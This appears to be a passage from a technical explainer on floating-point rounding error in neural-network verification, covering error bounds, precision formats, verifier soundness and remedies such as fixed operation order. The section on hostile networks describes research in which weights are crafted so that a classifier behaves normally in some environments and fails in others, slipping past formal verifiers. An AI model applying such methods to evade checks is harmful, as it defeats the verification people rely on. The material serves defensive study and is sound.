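In the running example, each first- and second-layer sum has two terms whose absolute values total at most 2, so ρ = 2 · u · 2 = 4u. Suppose the library's tanh is off by at most 2u. Each neuron's rounding error is then at most 6u. Keeping the signs multiplies this by 3.5, giving 21u, and the final weighted sum adds 2 · u · 1.5 = 3u. The program r therefore stays within 24u of the smooth network f.

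The table adds this term to the gap bounds of 0.07 for nine equal chords and 0.026 for the optimal nine segments. Float16 and bfloat16 are both 16-bit formats. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of magnitudes but has only 8 significant bits, compared with 11 for float16.

| Format | u | Rounding term | Limit for equal chords | Limit for optimal segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 0.00000006 | 0.0000014 | 1.130 (proved) | 1.174 (proved) |
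| Float16 | 0.00049 | 0.012 | 1.118 (undecided) | 1.162 (proved) |
| Bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.094 | 1.036 (undecided) | 1.080 (undecided) |

In single precision, the rounding term is about 50,000 times smaller than the gap bound for equal chords. In float16, the rounding term is large enough to make the equal-chord surrogate fail, because the surrogate's output reaches 1.124. In bfloat16, no surrogate could succeed with this margin, because the smooth network's maximum of 1.134 plus 0.094 is 1.228, which exceeds 1.2.

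### When rounding dominates

The term grows with layer width, because both n and the sum of absolute values increase. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1 and absolute weights that add up to 30, the pre-activation is off by at most 0.0018 in single precision and at most 14.6 in float16. The float16 bound is useless for an activation whose output stays between −1 and 1.

Most 16-bit programs avoid this by keeping the running sum in single precision. The product of two float16 numbers is exact in that format, so the sum is off by 0.0018 as before, and rounding the result back to float16 adds at most 0.0078 to the error. Developers have to check that their hardware works this way, because PyTorch lets some graphics processors round the intermediate sums to 16 bits for speed, and allows this by default for bfloat16.

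Rounding errors and replacement errors pass through the same later layers, so comparing them at a single neuron usually shows which one matters. In the six-layer example, where the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5, suppose each neuron has 100 inputs between −1 and 1. The single-precision rounding error at each neuron is then at most 0.00003, while the replacement error of the optimal nine-segment tanh is at most 0.0075. These bounds grow to 0.12 and 29 at the output. Reducing the replacement error to the level of the rounding error would take about 230 equal-width segments per tanh on [−2, 2], far more than an exact solver could handle in a network of this size.

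The rounding term therefore matters most when the other terms are small or absent. If the developers deploy the surrogate itself, rounding is the only difference between g and its program. Rounding can also be the largest term when the deployed activation is a very accurate polynomial and a direct verifier produced the proof about f.

The worst-case bound is usually pessimistic, because individual rounding errors partly cancel. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) models these errors as random with mean zero and derives bounds that, for n inputs, grow with √n instead of n. With 1,000 inputs, the bound is about 32 times smaller, apart from a constant that depends on the chosen confidence. Such bounds help predict test results, but a proof that must hold for every input can't rely on them. The zero-mean assumption also fails on hardware that always rounds sums down.

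*Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error analysis* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) shows which neurons need more precision. A neuron's relative error is proportional to how strongly its terms cancel, multiplied by how sensitive its activation is to its input. A tanh neuron is insensitive when its input is far from zero, so summing its terms in low precision adds little error. The paper's algorithm computes a whole layer in low precision, estimates both factors from the results, and recomputes only the sensitive neurons in higher precision. Because the estimates come from low-precision results, the method reduces typical errors but doesn't prove a smaller bound.

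None of these bounds covers overflow, where a value exceeds the largest number the format can hold. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a vector with two entries of 10²⁰. Its Euclidean norm, about 1.4 × 10²⁰, fits in single precision, but the squares needed to compute it do not, so the program returns infinity. A proof has to rule out overflow in intermediate values as well as outputs.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

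Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results. They tested image classifiers with a complete verifier that ignored rounding in the deployed network. For several PyTorch implementations of the same network, they found images that the verifier had declared robust but that the implementation classified differently after a slight alteration. In these cases, the verified property held with a margin of almost zero, so requiring a margin larger than the rounding error would have prevented the false conclusion. They also found that rounding errors differed between implementations, so a counterexample for one might not work on another.

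Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations but not in the deployed program's. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound.

In the two-line example, a verifier that uses interval arithmetic and follows the second order computes 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0 exactly, adds 0.1, and gets an interval around 0.1 that contains the exact answer and is at most a rounding error wide. A machine that follows the first order returns 0, which is outside this interval. Szász and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any fixed rounding mode of the usual floating-point standard if the machine may use any order. CROWN and zonotope methods have the same problem, because on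 a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it computes the lower limit in an order that gives the smallest possible result and the upper limit in an order that gives the largest. Finding those orders looks hard, since sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. The bound of Jeannerod and Rump avoids the search by covering all orders at once, but gives a wider interval.

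The dot-product bound covers only programs that add up the products directly. Some libraries compute convolutions with the Winograd algorithm, which rearranges the arithmetic to save multiplications but makes larger errors. Jia and Rinard expected that sound rounding bounds could be extended to it, but nobody had yet studied how well they would work. A proof that uses the dot-product bound should therefore require the runtime to switch such algorithms off.

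### Ordinary rounding and hostile networks

People can build networks whose deployed behaviour departs completely from the verified model. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this by altering digit classifiers and running them in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and batch size. One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in three environments and 0.11% in the other five. They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four such networks. All ten detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest network, and none detected it in two of the others.

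Rounding in an ordinary trained network is a different problem, because nobody has arranged for small errors to have large effects. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a rounding margin in both situations. It starts from a formally verified program that certifies a classification when the top score's lead exceeds the most that a permitted change to the input could take away. That program assumes the network uses exact arithmetic.

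For ordinary single-precision networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes with a Euclidean length between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes people normally study, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among 8-bit images found no false certificates. The search doesn't prove that none exist, but most certified images had a margin much larger than the rounding error.

The hostile test used networks with weights chosen to enlarge rounding errors. These networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the exact-arithmetic certifier accepted them much as before. But the search found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates on three image datasets, all for ordinary test images and changes of the usual size.

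Murray's remedy subtracts two rounding terms from the lead, one for the original input and one for the altered input. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace them, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are. The terms are computed recursively, layer by layer, from the dot-product error, and two further inequalities per layer rule out overflow. With these terms, the certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. On the hostile networks, however, it certified nothing at the usual sizes.

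For ordinary networks, the loss varied. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision:

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding term | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
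| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The photograph network has the same hidden layers as the 62-class character network but lost 27 percentage points, compared with one for the character network. Its inputs are about 200 times as large as the permitted change, while the character inputs are 35 times as large. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input but the allowance for the change does not, so rounding takes up much more of the lead.

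The last column uses a second run in double precision. At the input itself, it replaces the worst-case estimate with the measured difference between the two runs plus a tiny bound on the double-precision error. The second run also tightens the bounds on the sizes of hidden values for all nearby inputs. The result is still a proof because every measurement has a bound on its own error. The rounding terms invalidated no certificates in double precision, but no input passed in float16.

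The theory requires activations that the machine computes without rounding. ReLU, hard tanh and a chord surrogate written as weighted sums of ReLUs qualify, but a library's tanh does not. Murray expects activations computed with rounding to add one more term, and the analysis by El arar and colleagues already includes such a term for a single input.

A rounding margin protects against hostile weights only if it is computed from the actual weights and precision. Verification with such a margin should reject the networks of Szász and colleagues, since a valid bound must cover any deviation that rounding and reordering can cause. A margin estimated from tests gives no such protection, because the tests may run in an environment where the network behaves normally.

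### Remedies and what they cost

**Fixing the order.** If the machine always uses one known order, precision and rounding rule, a verifier can follow the same steps and compute intervals that contain the deployed output. Thinking Machines wrote GPU routines whose order of operations does not depend on the batch size. Before the change, a language model set to always pick the most probable word gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests; afterwards, all 1,000 answers were the same. Matrix multiplication became about 20% slower, and the time for a serving test rose from 26 seconds to 42. The results can still change with a new processor or library version, so the proof has to specify both.

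**Fixed-point arithmetic.** Integer networks avoid the ordering problem, and Jia and Rinard suggest them as an alternative, as do Szász and colleagues. However, integer networks round more coarsely. In the running example, the gap bound was 0.068 with the 8-bit tanh table and 0.0000014 with single precision.

A software verifier can analyse the C program with its exact floating-point behaviour, which would make a separate rounding term unnecessary. Current tools are far from doing this for useful networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, from single activations to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for functions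 such as tanh barely helped. The wrong verdicts are the more serious problem, because a proof cannot rely on a verifier that sometimes accepts unsafe programs.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network file that a verifier reads and the program that runs. The ONNX file format does not specify the order of operations, and some of its operators have no precise mathematical definition. In the long term, they propose a single programming language for training, specification and deployment, with types that can express properties of floating-point numbers, so that the proof would apply to the program itself. No existing tool has all the features they want, and adopting such a language would probably mean rebuilding much of today's machine-learning software. A working group is developing a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems, which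 could help sooner.

For an ordinary single-precision network, the dot-product bound takes the least work of these options, since it needs only the weights and one pass through the layers. Fixing the operation order is worthwhile when that bound is too large or when engineers need to reproduce a failure exactly.

### Checking the shipped build

Tests on the finished build can expose a mistake in the chain of bounds, but they can't replace the bounds. The tests should compare the build against an independent double-precision implementation of f that reads the same weights. In the running example, the rounding error of this reference is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

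1. Run both programs on stored test inputs, using the target device, the shipped libraries and every batch size the product will use.
2. Search for inputs that make the difference as large as possible. Gradient methods work for differences between activation formulas. For rounding, Jia and Rinard observed that tiny input changes move the output almost at random, so small random changes around the worst inputs found so far are a better guide.
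3. Include inputs that push pre-activations to the ends of their proved ranges, where a wrong range or an overflow would show up.
4. Compare each measured difference with the bound for that particular step, as well as with the total margin.

The fourth step catches errors that checking only the total margin would miss. Suppose the device computes the running example in TF32 instead of full single precision. Reading only 10 fractional bits can shift the output by around 0.001, which is far below the total margin of 0.07 but hundreds of times the 0.0000014 that the proof allows between f and r.

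If an observed difference exceeds the proved bound δ by more than the reference's own error, the argument contains a mistake. The cause may be a different GELU formula, a pre-activation range estimated from data, a lower precision than the proof assumed, or an algorithm that the rounding bound does not cover. Raising δ to the largest observed difference would not repair the proof, because tests can miss larger ones.

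Small differences in every test are weaker evidence. One of the hostile networks that Szász and colleagues built behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, so weights from an untrusted source need the computed bound even if the build does well in every test. For trusted weights, the tests mainly catch problems caused by changes in the surrounding software, so developers should repeat them whenever a library, driver or device changes.
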